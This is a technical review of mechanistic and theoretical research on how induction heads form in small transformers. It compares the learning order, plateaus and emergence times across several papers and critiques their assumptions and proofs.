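| 7 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 85% | 26% | 0.10 | 0 |

α reaches 7 at a time of about 24,700, slightly before the approximate solution runs away. For roughly 99% of this time, the loss stays above 0.99. It then falls to 0.10 in about 220 time units, and most of that fall takes place in the last 13.

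The equations also show why the final rise takes a time of order N. The approximation puts the time left before the runaway at about 2N²e^(−α)/β. The first head begins to work properly when e^α is comparable to 2N, which leaves a time of about N/β. After that, the rates are no longer of order 1/N², because the record contains a substantial share of the item. The wait grows with N² and the final rise only with N, so the drop takes up a smaller fraction of training as the context gets longer.

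This also explains how gradient descent can build a circuit whose parts depend on each other. Each attention layer can start learning before the other is complete, because the untrained first layer already provides something for β to match, and even a small β produces a gradient that increases α. Both parameters grow steadily during the long plateau, but the loss barely falls because their effects are still divided among about 200 positions.

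γ behaves in an unexpected way during the drop. It rises well above 1, because the second head still gives most of its attention to other positions and a larger output multiplier compensates for this. At α = 7, the correct label has only 26% of the attention, but multiplying by 2.8 gives it a coefficient of about 0.71 in the output. The other vectors do little damage because each has a coefficient of only about 0.01, and they point in different directions. As the attention becomes sharper, the best value of γ returns towards 1. This does not contradict the bound of 3/2 in the proof, which applies only while α and β are bounded by constants and N is large.

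### What the threshold of one half measures

Muşat and colleagues date the emergence of both the induction head and in-context learning to the moment when all three parameters exceed 1/2. The table shows that this is too early. At N = 100, when α reaches 1/2, the loss is about 0.995, practically the same as that of a model that outputs the context average. The last label's attention to its item is 0.83%, compared with 0.50% in an untrained first layer. In the second layer, the query's attention to the correct label has increased from 0.500% to 0.504%.

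For the label to give half of its attention to its item, e^α must equal 2N − 2. With N = 100, this means α must be ln 198 ≈ 5.3. Even then, the second head puts only about 3% of its attention on the correct label, and the loss is roughly 0.91. The required α increases with the logarithm of N, so no fixed threshold on α can identify a working head for every context length.

The consequences for timing are less serious, because α reaches 1/2 in about 70% of the time it takes for the loss to drop, and the large-N calculation gives both times as multiples of N². The quadratic law therefore probably holds for a working head too, with a constant of about 2.5 instead of 1.7. But this conclusion depends on the large-N approximation, since the published proof ends when α reaches 1/2 and gives only a lower bound on when the loss falls.

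### The experiment on emergence times

To check the theorem, Muşat and colleagues trained the simplified model for different values of N and recorded when the parameters emerged. They used D = 256, batches of 64 sequences and a learning rate of 100, and confined the weights to the directions of α, β and γ. As the theorem requires, the inputs were orthonormal, the weights started at zero, and the query always matched the last pair. They report that the emergence times agree with the predictions, including the quadratic growth of the total time.

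For α and β, the threshold was lowered from 0.5 to 0.1 to make their separation easier to see. In the large-N formula, β reaches 0.1 at about 0.20N² and α at about 0.87N², a ratio of more than four, compared with about 1.8 at a threshold of 0.5. However, the lower threshold also moves the measured crossing times even further from when the model starts to solve the task.

Every sequence in the experiment has the same loss under these conditions, so a batch of 64 contains no more information than a single sequence, and there is no sampling noise. In effect, the runs solve the three growth equations in small steps. They confirm the algebra and show that the quadratic law already appears at moderate N (at most 128, since D must be at least 2N). They can't show whether the law holds when the other weights are free to change, the vectors overlap or the query varies.

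The length of the vectors also affects the timing. If all vectors are orthogonal but have a squared length of κ instead of 1, the loss is κ times as large and a match between two vectors scores κ times as much. Gradient flow then raises these scores κ³ times as fast, but γ only κ times as fast. There is therefore a long wait for attention after γ has grown only if N is much larger than κ². For standard normal vectors in 32 dimensions, κ is about 32 and κ² about 1,000, whereas the main run with all 19 pseudo-parameters had N = 16. That run supports the choice of the three parameters, but it is weak evidence about the timing law. This scaling argument is an inference from the equations, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

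### Which pair the query matches

Fixing the query to the last pair simplifies the loss, but it also affects how fast β grows early in training. Whichever pair the query matches, while attention is still uniform, β grows at a rate of γ/N times the amount by which the queried item's share of its label's record exceeds its average share over all the records the query can attend to. For the last pair, this amount is 1/(2N), which gives the rate of γ/(2N²) found above. The label of an earlier pair has fewer positions before it, so the item makes up more of its record, and it makes up all of the first label's record.

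If the query is equally likely to match any pair, the average initial push on β at N = 100 is about 5.6 times as strong as when the query always matches the last pair, which is the case that Muşat and colleagues analyse. The ratio grows roughly with the logarithm of N. The last pair is the slowest case, at least at the start, so with random queries the total time might grow slightly more slowly than N². Muşat and colleagues prove nothing about random queries, and I would not rely on this estimate for the later stages, because an early item also appears in the records of all later positions, which then compete with the correct label.

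The ban on attending to oneself seems less important, because without it β starts to grow at the same rate to leading order.

### Context length and bursty data

Based on the role of N, Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness, the clustering of items that favours in-context learning, shortens the effective context by reducing the distance between items of the same class. They add that special position embeddings might have a similar benefit, but they test neither idea.

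N matters in this model because it determines how many positions share the attention. Distance cannot explain its effect, because the untrained heads attend uniformly to positions at all distances, and the last pair, which is closest to the query, produces the weakest initial signal for β.

Repetition, however, would help. If the last pair appears twice in a row among the 100 pairs, the correct label makes up twice as much of the context average, so the best γ is nearly 2. The two copies of the label also have about three times as much of the queried item in their records as the single label did, because the second copy comes after both copies of the item. Together, these effects make β grow about six times as fast at first, which agrees with Reddy's results on burstiness. So the idea of a shorter effective context is plausible if "effective context" means the number of competing positions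 per useful one.

A language model is also trained to predict every token, while the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues is trained only on the loss at the final position, after all N pairs. Many of the language model's predictions come early in the text, where there are few positions to attend to, so a longer context may not delay the induction head as much as the quadratic law suggests. Context length does seem to matter in practice, since *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* finds that a simple equation combining it with batch size predicts when induction heads form.

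## Extending the argument from one task to a class of tasks

The 19-dimensional subspace belongs to a single task, in which every vector is new and memorising is useless. In their 2026 follow-up, Musat and colleagues replace it with a class of tasks in which memorising can help, and they allow any number of layers and heads. (Tiberiu Muşat is the first author of both papers, and the later one prints his name without the diacritic.)

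### Tasks made of blocks

In a block-list task, the input consists of blocks of k tokens followed by a query, and the model has to predict the answer. The in-context bigram task has blocks of two tokens. After "a b, g h, c d, g", the answer is h, so this is the item-label task. The in-context trigram task has blocks of three tokens and a query of two, and the model has to match both query tokens before it copies the block's third token. In a two-hop task, the blocks form a chain. After "b c, a b, a", the model has to go from a to b and then to c.

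Each block starts at a random position offset, which stands for an unknown number of irrelevant words before it. A head can therefore use positions to look back within a block, but not to find a different block.

The vocabulary consists of common and rare tokens. Common tokens keep the same embedding in every sequence, and each has one usual partner, which the model can memorise. Rare tokens get a new random embedding for every sequence, so the model can learn their partners only from the context.

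### The theorem and its assumptions

According to the theorem, if the merged key-query matrices and the output matrix are all sums of certain basic matrices, the average gradient is also such a sum, and gradient descent on the population loss never leaves the space that the basic matrices span. Musat and colleagues call this space an invariant manifold. In the merged matrices it is a linear subspace, like the 19-dimensional one.

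The proof follows the same plan as the rotation argument for the single task, but with different symmetries. One symmetry relabels the common tokens while keeping partners together, and the other shifts all the position offsets. Under relabelling, pairs of common tokens fall into three groups: a token with itself, a token with its partner, and two unrelated tokens. The average gradient must weight all pairs in a group equally. If the embeddings average to zero, the term for unrelated tokens disappears, leaving only the terms for a token with itself and a token with its partner.

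| | Single task (2025) | Block-list tasks (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | zero weights | any weights in the subspace |
| Gradient | population loss | population loss |
| Symmetry of the content | all rotations | relabellings that preserve partners |
| Content vectors | may overlap | orthogonal |
| Positions | random vectors | sinusoidal, with random offsets |
| Layers and heads | two layers with one head each | any number |
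| Values | whole rows, which the layer appends | fixed maps into separate subspaces |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy |

The symmetry condition is much weaker than requiring isotropic data. The condition on the starting point is only nominally weaker, because the induction step in Muşat and colleagues' proof also works from any point in their subspace.

The orthogonal embeddings are a stronger requirement, and the formal version of this assumption is contradictory. It requires the common-token embeddings to be orthogonal, to have equal length and to sum to zero. But the squared length of a sum of orthogonal vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so only zero vectors could meet all three conditions. The flaw looks repairable by replacing orthogonality with an equal cosine between every pair, which is −1/15 for sixteen vectors of equal length that sum to zero. Relabelling the vectors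 is then still a symmetry, and the same two relations remain.

### What the coordinates mean and how many there are

Each coordinate in an attention layer measures the strength of one comparison between the attending position and the attended position. The coordinate specifies which information to compare from each position and how the two pieces must be related.

Two tokens can be the same, or one can be the other's usual partner. Musat and colleagues write C for the matrix that maps each common token to its partner. Two positions can be the same or up to k − 1 steps apart, and powers of a rotation matrix M express these relations. Together, the token and position relations number k + 2. For bigrams, applying M twice gives the identity, as it did for the matrix that swapped the halves of the position vectors in the simpler model.

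The information can be a position's own token and position, or anything that earlier heads have fetched. Each layer multiplies the number of sources by H + 1, where H is the number of heads per layer. A head in layer ℓ therefore has

(k + 2)(H + 1)^(2(ℓ − 1))

coordinates. The output matrix has 2(H + 1)^L coordinates after L layers, because it can predict either the token it reads or that token's partner. The number does not depend on the vocabulary, the number of blocks or the width of the model.

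| Layers | Heads per layer | Tokens per block | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1,428 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2,786 |

The paper gives the values 28 and 1,428, and the others follow from the same rule. The smallest case has nine coordinates more than the 19 pseudo-parameters. They come from C, which adds a second option in each of the nine places where the earlier model could only match content with identical content. (The match with the 28 tables of the full transformer is a coincidence.)

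### In-context bigrams and the competition with memorisation

Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and about 50,000 weights on in-context bigrams. Each sequence had four pairs and a query, and each token was rare with probability 0.9. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 sequences for 250 steps.

Of the 28 directions, only α, β, γ and the memorising direction, which Musat and colleagues call δ, grew appreciably. In the paper's example, "Turing" usually follows "Alan", but the current text contains "Alan Baker". At the next "Alan", δ makes "Turing" more likely, while the induction head makes "Baker" more likely. δ contributes nothing after a rare name.

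δ levelled off before the other three had moved much. A larger initial gradient probably doesn't explain its head start. A rough calculation for a zero start, which is not in the paper, gives δ and γ about the same initial slope, because a tenth of the queries are common and the untrained second head gives about a ninth of its attention to the correct label. But δ solves its share of the queries by itself, whereas γ can only output an average of the context until β and α have grown.

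The group then removed selected directions from the trained model. They measured in-context accuracy on sequences of rare tokens, and in-weights accuracy on common tokens in a shuffled context that did not contain the answer.

| Directions kept | Training loss (nats) | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
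| α, β, γ | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 4.34 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When any one of α, β and γ was missing, in-context accuracy was at most 0.05. This experiment therefore tested whether the three directions are necessary in the trained model, which the earlier restricted training runs could not show. More surprisingly, the model answers 99% of the in-weights questions correctly with δ alone, but the full model answers only 22%. The model has stored the associations, but the tokens that the second head copies from the context appear to outweigh them. These numbers come from a single random seed.

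#### How much memorising slows the induction head

Musat and colleagues turn Reddy's explanation of the competition between memorising and copying into a formula. Let r be the share of queries that are rare, and v the share of common queries whose partner in the context differs from the usual one. Once δ is large, the gradient that drives the induction head shrinks by the factor

r + (1 − r)v

This factor is the share of queries that the model can't answer by memorising. If 10% of queries are rare and common tokens always keep their partners, the factor is 0.1. If 20% of the common queries instead have an unusual partner, it rises to 0.28. With no rare tokens and no unusual partners, it is zero, so the induction head gets no signal.

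The formula compares gradients at the same weights and does not give the time at which the head emerges. If δ were already large at the start, a factor of 0.1 would make the head take ten times as long. In the run described above, the factor was 0.9, so memorising removed only a tenth of the gradient. That run shows the order in which the circuits form, but it can't show a long delay. The proof also assumes that the query's usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the context by chance. With four pairs and 16 common tokens, the error from this assumption is of order 0.025 in this run, but it would be of order 0.25 if all tokens were common.

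In a companion theorem, the relevant pair appears b times and the induction gradient is b times as large, provided the context contains many more pairs than b. Two copies therefore double the gradient. The sixfold speed-up calculated earlier for two adjacent copies also comes from a larger γ and the second copy's fuller record. If the copies are placed at random, the gain from that record averages to zero at leading order. Neither theorem extends the quadratic law for the emergence time to the wider class.

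### Three layers and three possible heads

In a three-layer model with one head per layer, three different pairs of heads can form an induction head:

| Layers | Previous-token step | Matching step | Output reads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | α | β | layer 2 (γ) |
| 1 and 3 | α | β′ | layer 3 (γ′) |
| 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | layer 3 (γ′) |

To find out which circuit wins, Musat and colleagues trained several thousand models on sequences of rare tokens. They trained only these seven coordinates, starting β and β″ at random values between 0 and 0.6 and the rest at zero. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

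Whether a circuit wins can depend on the initial values of coordinates outside that circuit. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when its own coordinate, β″, starts large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a large initial β, which it does not use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs both β and β″ to start large, although β″ belongs to a competing circuit.

Musat and colleagues explain this by cooperation and competition between circuits. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share α, so growth in one helps the other. A large β″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and so may help the one in layers 1 and 2. The plots of 12 individual runs appear to support this account, but it remains a conjecture. Sharing a coordinate can't be the whole explanation, since the circuits that end in layer 3 share γ′ and still compete.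 An ordinary random start also varies every weight, so a map over two coordinates can't predict which circuit will win in that case.

### Longer chains

Before either theorem, *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) had studied chains of D retrieval steps empirically. A typical question is where Larry lives, given that Larry lives with Frank, Frank lives with Alice, and Alice lives in Berlin.

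Longer chains need more layers. Muşat assumes that a position can attend to another only if they already share a token or a position code, and that it then copies everything there. The stretch of the chain represented at a position can therefore at most triple in each layer, so the model needs at least log₃(2D) layers. The bound is loose, since it allows a single layer for D = 1, but Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer of modest size can't perform induction on long inputs.

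The training target mattered more than depth. Muşat trained 64 transformers of one to eight layers to output only the last token of a three-step chain. All of them failed, with a final squared error above 0.7, compared with about 1 for always answering zero. He trained another 64 to output every token along a five-step chain. These learned the tokens in order, although the later ones needed more layers. He calls the intermediate targets an implicit curriculum.

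A 24-layer model trained on four-step chains made little progress for 450 of its 800 training epochs. Then an induction head formed abruptly in layers 14 and 21. A head in layer 22 soon reused it to retrieve the second token, and heads in layers 23 and 24 later retrieved the third and fourth. Three 12-layer models trained on three-step chains all began by connecting the two tokens of each pair, but their circuits differed after that. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough.

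#### A two-hop circuit in coordinates

In the 2026 paper, Musat and colleagues describe such circuits more precisely. They trained five-layer models with one head per layer on two-hop chains with a mixture of one-hop and two-hop targets, using AdamW for 50,000 steps. They then projected the trained weights onto the 1,428 predicted directions and repeatedly removed the direction that mattered least to the loss.

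One model needed only its first three layers. With the sequence b c a b a, its main circuit works as follows:

| Position | Token | Layer 1 fetches | Layer 2 fetches | Layer 3 fetches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | c | b | – | – |
| 4 | b | a | c | – |
| 5 | a (query) | – | b | the contents of position 4, including c |

Layer 1 creates the usual records. In layer 2, the b at position 4 attends to position 2, which holds the record "b", and copies c. The query attends to position 4, which holds the record "a", and copies b, the one-hop answer. In layer 3, the query attends to position 4 again and can now copy c, which layer 2 placed there. The circuit needs four coordinates: α, β, a copy of β in layer 3, and an output coordinate that reads the token that layer 2 copied and layer 3 passed on.

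The circuit may also explain why intermediate targets help. One-hop questions train α and β directly, and the second hop then needs only the same comparison in a later layer. Without those questions, every part would depend on a signal weakened by several untrained layers. This is an inference, since Musat and colleagues do not derive the order of growth for two hops.

The other model solved the task partly by position. Its query first retrieves b and b's position. In a later layer, it uses that position to return to the same place and retrieve c. Training can therefore produce a circuit that relies on copied positions, even though the two-layer models matched tokens.

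| Weights kept | Accuracy, token-based model | Accuracy, partly position-based model |
|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| 1,428 predicted directions | 0.906 | 0.953 |
| Directions that survived the search | 0.844 (5 directions) | 0.922 (7 directions) |
| The four main directions | 0.719 | 0.594 |

The projection does not reduce accuracy, which is the best evidence in the paper that the predicted coordinates capture what a trained model computes. This evidence comes from two models, both wide enough for every source of information to have its own subspace. The last two rows also show that the textbook circuit is incomplete. The main text calls the gain from the additional directions marginal, but in the position-based model they raise accuracy from 0.594 to 0.922, which the appendix rightly calls more than a slight refinement.

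### How far the generalisation reaches

The new framework is no longer limited to one task, two layers and data that rule out memorising. It still uses exact gradients, merged key-query matrices and ready-made value maps. The separate subspaces also become impractical in larger models because they require so many dimensions. The two-layer bigram model needs 4 × 32 = 128 dimensions, and the five-layer models need 32 × 32 = 1,024. At the same base size, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need about 750 trillion.

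An appendix extends the theorem to feed-forward networks, but the argument fails as written. It requires the network's nonlinear function to commute with every shift of the position offsets. A shift by half a turn reverses the sign of all position vectors, and the proof uses this shift to rule out comparisons between tokens and positions. The usual nonlinear functions do not commute with this sign reversal. ReLU, for example, maps 1 to 1 but maps −1 to 0 instead of −1.

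The symmetry between tokens is the hardest assumption to carry over to language. If partnerships run in only one direction, as from "Alan" to "Turing", Musat and colleagues find five relations between tokens instead of two, which raises the count for the two-layer bigram model from 28 to 55. In their general method, the number of relations is the number of groups into which the symmetries sort all pairs of tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words with no exact symmetries, every pair forms its own group. This gives 2.5 billion relations, one for each entry in a word-by-word matrix, so the theorem no longer restricts what training can learn about tokens.

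## Other proofs of how induction heads are learned, and the order they find

In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the output layer learns first, then the second attention layer, then the first attention layer. Their equations give this order when all three parameters start at zero and train together. Other groups have derived induction heads under different conditions, and in two of their analyses the first attention layer learns before the second. Much of this disagreement comes from how the proofs set up training, especially which weights they hold fixed and which they start above zero.

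### Three gradient steps, starting at the output

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed a task that requires both memorised and in-context associations. They generated sequences using the frequencies of characters and character pairs in a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters. A few trigger characters in each sequence are exceptions to these frequencies, because the same output character follows every occurrence of a given trigger. This output character changes from one sequence to the next. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the output characters after their first occurrence with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and with 95% accuracy when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

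Bietti and colleagues simplified the transformer for their analysis. They froze the embeddings and most value and output matrices at their random initial values and set the query matrices to the identity. They trained only the key matrices of both attention layers, the output matrix of the second head and a linear feed-forward layer. Each trained matrix works as an associative memory, a weighted sum of products that each link an input vector to an output vector.

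A gradient step can write such a memory even when the input contains many irrelevant vectors. If a matrix starts at zero, must predict a label y from an input x, and all S labels are equally likely, one step with learning rate η gives

W = (η/S) Σₖ uₖ (E[x | y = k] − E[x])ᵀ

where uₖ is the output vector for label k. Only the difference between the average input for label k and the overall average enters the matrix. Anything in the input that is unrelated to the label cancels.

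The theorem uses one such step per matrix, each on the population loss. Three assumptions simplify the calculation: the sequences have a single trigger, all characters are equally likely, and the loss includes only the prediction after the trigger's second occurrence. T is the sequence length.

The model learns the output matrix of the second head first. Attention is still uniform, so the head returns the average of all the characters in the context. A sequence whose answer is k always contains k, while other sequences may not, so the step links a fetched k to the logit of k, with a strength of about η/(ST). Accuracy stays near chance because the other characters in the context also raise their own logits.

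The second layer's key matrix is learned next. The untrained first layer's records are again plain averages. If the output character first appears near the middle of the sequence, the trigger makes up about 2/T of the record there, compared with about 0.7/T of the average record. This difference is enough for the gradient to link the trigger with its copy in the records. The model still predicts badly because every record after the first trigger contains some of the trigger, and the query attends to all of these positions.

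The last step changes the first layer's key matrix. It links position t to position t − 1 with a strength proportional to the probability that the trigger first occurs at t − 1, divided by t. Early positions therefore get a stronger signal, and in the group's experiments the model learned the links between early positions much sooner than those between late ones.

The updates depend on each other in the same way as Muşat and colleagues' parameters do. The second layer's update is multiplied by the strength of the output matrix, and the first layer's update is multiplied by the strengths of both later matrices. If all three matrices start at zero, training each for a single step works only in the order output matrix, second layer, first layer, because in any other order at least one step would have no gradient.

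The proof imposes this order, but experiments with frozen layers support it. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, training the key matrices achieved nothing, but the output matrix learned the right associations while the key matrices were still random. The second layer's key matrix also learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first layer's did with the second frozen, although training both together seemed to help.

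The theorem applies to a rather different setting from these experiments. Besides unlimited data and nearly orthogonal embeddings, the proof needs a vocabulary size S that is large compared with the sequence length T. For the second layer, the signal is of order 1/T and the error bound is of order T/S, so the bound is useful only if S is much larger than T². In the experiments, S is 65 and T is 256. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and say a finer analysis could improve it.

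When they trained all the layers together, including the feed-forward layer, the model learned the general letter-pair frequencies before the induction head. Using fewer triggers, rarer triggers or triggers that varied between sequences delayed the induction head. They suggest that the first two changes slow the learning of the output matrix because the model sees fewer output characters. They also suggest that varying the triggers slows the learning of the key matrices, which then have more characters to match.

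### Learning which position matters

Nichani and colleagues study a task in which the model has to discover which earlier position, if any, each token depends on. A fixed graph assigns each position at most one earlier position, its parent. For every sequence, they draw a new table of transition probabilities, which gives the probability of each token given its parent's token. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it.

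If the parent is always the preceding position, each sequence is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The solution is an induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current token. After A B A C A, it gives B and C each a probability of one half. If the parent of each even position is the preceding odd one, the sequence consists of pairs, much like items and labels.

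The theorem concerns a simplified model with only two trainable tables. The first-layer table contains a score for every pair of positions, and the second-layer table contains a score for every pair of tokens. The output is fixed, so the predicted probability of a token is the attention its occurrences receive. The first-layer table starts at zero and the second-layer table at a small multiple of the identity, β₀I. Gradient descent on the population loss trains only the first-layer table, then only the second-layer table.

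To see why the first stage finds the graph, consider the effect of more attention from position i to position j. The second head then becomes more likely to copy the token at i whenever the query matches the token at j. This helps to the extent that the two tokens follow the transition table. Up to a common factor and small errors, the signal in favour of j is

gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ (π(b|a)/μ(b)) · P(token a at j, token b at i) ] − 1

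where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens, π(b|a) is the probability that b follows a, μ(b) is the overall frequency of b, and E averages over transition tables.

When j is the parent of i, gᵢⱼ equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how far their joint distribution is from independence. By the data processing inequality, a token can't carry more information about a distant descendant than the intermediate tokens do. Nichani and colleagues use this to prove that the parent's signal is larger than any other position's. Positions without a parent receive almost no signal, so their attention stays nearly uniform.

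The first stage takes at most

C T² log T / (η₁β₀)

steps, where η₁ is its learning rate and C depends on the vocabulary size and the distribution of transition tables. For a Markov chain, β₀ must be at most of order T^(−3/2). This keeps the second layer's softmax almost linear, which the calculation of the gradient requires. The model's predictions hardly change during this stage and remain close to the token frequencies in the context. A nearly perfect previous-token head can therefore form without a visible fall in the loss.

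In the second stage, symmetry between the tokens reduces the second table to one number, β, which grows to order log T. The loss then comes close to the lowest possible value. The proof's lower bound on the growth of β implies that, for a fixed vocabulary and learning rate, this growth takes at most order T^(1/6) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The trained model also works for transition tables unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too improbable.

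Experiments without the two stages produced the same kind of circuit. Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of a disentangled transformer from zero on 20 random graphs. On average, 84% of the first-layer attention from positions with a parent went to that parent. This supports the final structure in the theorem but not the order in which it is learned, because with every matrix at zero the attention layers have no gradient until the output layer's weights change.

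### From token frequencies to token pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, also draw a new Markov chain for every sequence, usually with two or three different tokens, but they train the model to predict every token. The model's predictions pass through three phases during training. They are uniform at first, then follow the frequency of each token in the context (unigram predictions), and finally follow the frequencies of token pairs (bigram predictions).

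Unigram and bigram predictions differ for the sequence A B A B A B A. The unigram prediction gives A a probability of about 4/7 of coming next. The bigram prediction is based on what followed earlier A's, which was B all three times. If the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly, the best estimate of the probability that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

In the two-layer transformers, the loss fell quickly to the unigram level, stayed near it for a long time, then fell quickly again as the induction head formed. In a one-layer transformer, the loss never fell a second time. On chains where each token depends on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four phases, using one more token of context in each phase after the unigram phase.

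Edelman and colleagues base their theory on a minimal model without softmax or an output matrix. At each position, the first layer copies the position's own token with strength v₁, the token before it with strength v₂, the one before that with strength v₃, and so on. A matrix W then compares the current token with these copies. In the bigram solution, v₂ = 1, all other v are zero and W is the identity. In the unigram solution, v₁ = 1, all other v are zero and every entry of W is one, so every token matches every token equally.

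Their lemma starts with all entries of W and v at the same small positive value. After one gradient step, the diagonal of W has changed about four times as much as the other entries, which is already the right direction. But v has changed most at v₁, and the change shrinks with distance. v₂ becomes the largest entry only after another step. The second layer therefore learns first, for the same reason as before: as long as W treats all tokens alike, the score is the same whichever token the first layer has copied. Edelman and colleagues also saw signs of this order in the full transformer, but they describe that evidence as less clear.

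If W has hardly moved from uniform after the first step, W and a list that favours v₁ together amount to the unigram solution. Edelman and colleagues believe that a similar mechanism causes the plateau in the transformer.

#### A preference for odd distances

Before the model reaches the solution, its first layer also comes to attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back than to those an even number back, although only a distance of one is useful. This happens both in the minimal model's second gradient step and in the trained transformers. Edelman and colleagues relate it to the eigenvalues of the transition matrices.

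The formula of Nichani and colleagues gives a simple version of this explanation, which is not in either paper. For a chain with two tokens, let λ = π(A|A) + π(B|B) − 1. The signal for looking back m positions is then the average of λᵐ⁺¹ over all chains. With transition probabilities drawn uniformly, λ is negative as often as it is positive, so its odd powers average to zero:

| Tokens back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
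|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1/6 | 0 | 1/15 | 0 | 1/28 |

The correct distance has the strongest signal, but distances of three and five also have some.

#### Does the simpler solution help or hinder?

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram phase is a useful step by training transformers on chains in which token frequencies carry no information. These models learned the bigram solution faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution. The researchers conclude that the simpler unigram solution may delay learning of the better bigram solution.

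This seems to contradict Reddy's experiment with eight labels, in which most runs failed once guessing a label from the context no longer helped. One difference is that Reddy's partial solution gives the output layer its first gradient. The minimal model has no output layer to train, so it is not harmed when token frequencies become useless. Edelman and colleagues' transformers have an output layer, but they predict every token, including those early in the sequence. In a two-token chain with equal frequencies, tokens two steps apart match with probability (1 + λ²)/2, which is never below one half. Copying the average of a short context is therefore still slightly useful and could start to train the output layer. This explanation is an inference that neither group tested.

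### Several parents and a feed-forward layer

A word in text usually depends on several earlier words, so Markov chains with one parent per token model text poorly. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies chains in which each token depends on n earlier tokens at fixed distances. As in the previous two tasks, the transition probabilities change from sequence to sequence.

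Their transformer has several heads in the first attention layer, followed by a feed-forward layer with normalisation and a second attention layer. The first-layer heads ignore the tokens themselves and attend only by relative distance, within a limited window. The feed-forward layer then combines their outputs into features. The similarity between the features at two positions is

Σ c_S² · Π ⟨vₕ, vₕ′⟩

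where the sum runs over sets S of heads up to a certain size, the product runs over the heads h in S, and vₕ and vₕ′ are the outputs of head h at the two positions. The coefficients c_S are trainable.

The product lets the model require several matches at once. For example, one head might copy the previous token and another the token before that. If the coefficient for this pair of heads dominates, two positions are similar only when both copied tokens agree. Nichani and colleagues' construction for several parents has no feed-forward layer and adds the matches instead. A position with one match out of two gets half the full score, and only a very large weight in the second layer's softmax can suppress it.

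Chen and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss converges, and identify three phases. First, the feed-forward layer selects a set of parents using a modified χ² mutual information. Each first-layer head then concentrates on one of these parents. Finally, the parameter of the second attention layer grows, which sharpens the comparison between features. When each token has only one parent, the result reduces to an ordinary induction head and agrees with the theory of Nichani and colleagues.

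The model can learn in this order only if the second layer makes some use of the features from the beginning. Otherwise the feed-forward layer and the first-layer heads would not affect the prediction and would have no gradient.

### An induction head that arrives after a 4-gram

*How Transformers Get Rich* analyzes training by comparing two ways of predicting, rather than focusing on the order in which the layers learn. The target mixes a 4-gram, which predicts from the last three tokens by a fixed rule, with an in-context 2-gram, which requires an induction head. The model is a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks.

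Its position encoding makes the previous-token head especially simple. The encoding lowers the score of a token z positions back by p(z − 1), where p is a trainable number. In a long context, the previous token then gets a share 1 − e^(−p) of the attention, which is zero at p = 0 and about 95% at p = 3. The paper proves that the error in representing an induction head shrinks in proportion to e^(−p), regardless of sequence length.

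Training goes through four phases: the model learns part of the 4-gram, learning of the induction head stalls on a plateau, the head emerges abruptly, and training converges. The paper attributes the sharp transition to the different orders to which the 4-gram and induction head components depend on the attention parameters, and to each component's share of the target.

A simple calculation, not in the paper, shows how much the order of dependence can matter. Suppose a prediction improves, without saturating, in proportion to the product of several equal factors that each start at 0.01. Under gradient flow, a single factor reaches 1 after about one unit of time. Two factors take about 4.6 units to reach 1, because each grows in proportion to the other, and three take about 99.

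If the two components of the mixture shared no weights, reducing the in-context component to 10% of the loss would make its gradients ten times smaller and its waiting time ten times longer. Shared weights could change this.

This model thus switches from one predictor to another. Edelman and colleagues' model also switches, from unigrams to bigrams, but both of its predictors use the context. The 4-gram uses only the last three tokens, so it is closer to the letter-pair frequencies that Bietti and colleagues' model memorised first.

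### Why the orders differ

The equations of Muşat and colleagues help separate the effects of the different assumptions. In them, the growth of β (the second layer) depends on γ (the output layer), and the growth of α (the first layer) depends on both. A parameter can therefore begin to learn only when those of the later layers are nonzero, either because they have already learned or because the proof assumes they start above zero.

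Nichani and colleagues do the latter. They fix the output, which corresponds to γ = 1, and hold the second layer at β₀ while the first layer trains. If we make the same choice in the equations of Muşat and colleagues, the large-N approximation for α becomes

dα/dt ≈ β₀ e^α / (2N²)

and α runs away at t = 2N²/β₀. Since T is about 2N, this has the same dependence on β₀ and on the length of the sequence as Nichani and colleagues' bound, apart from the logarithm. That factor arises because their proof assumes the slowest possible growth throughout.

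The first layer learns first only because the procedure holds the second layer fixed. Starting β at a small positive value would not be enough to reverse the order. If α and β train together from α = 0 and β = β₀, they satisfy α = (β² − β₀²)/2 while N is large. With β₀ = 0.01, β is already about 1 when α reaches 1/2.

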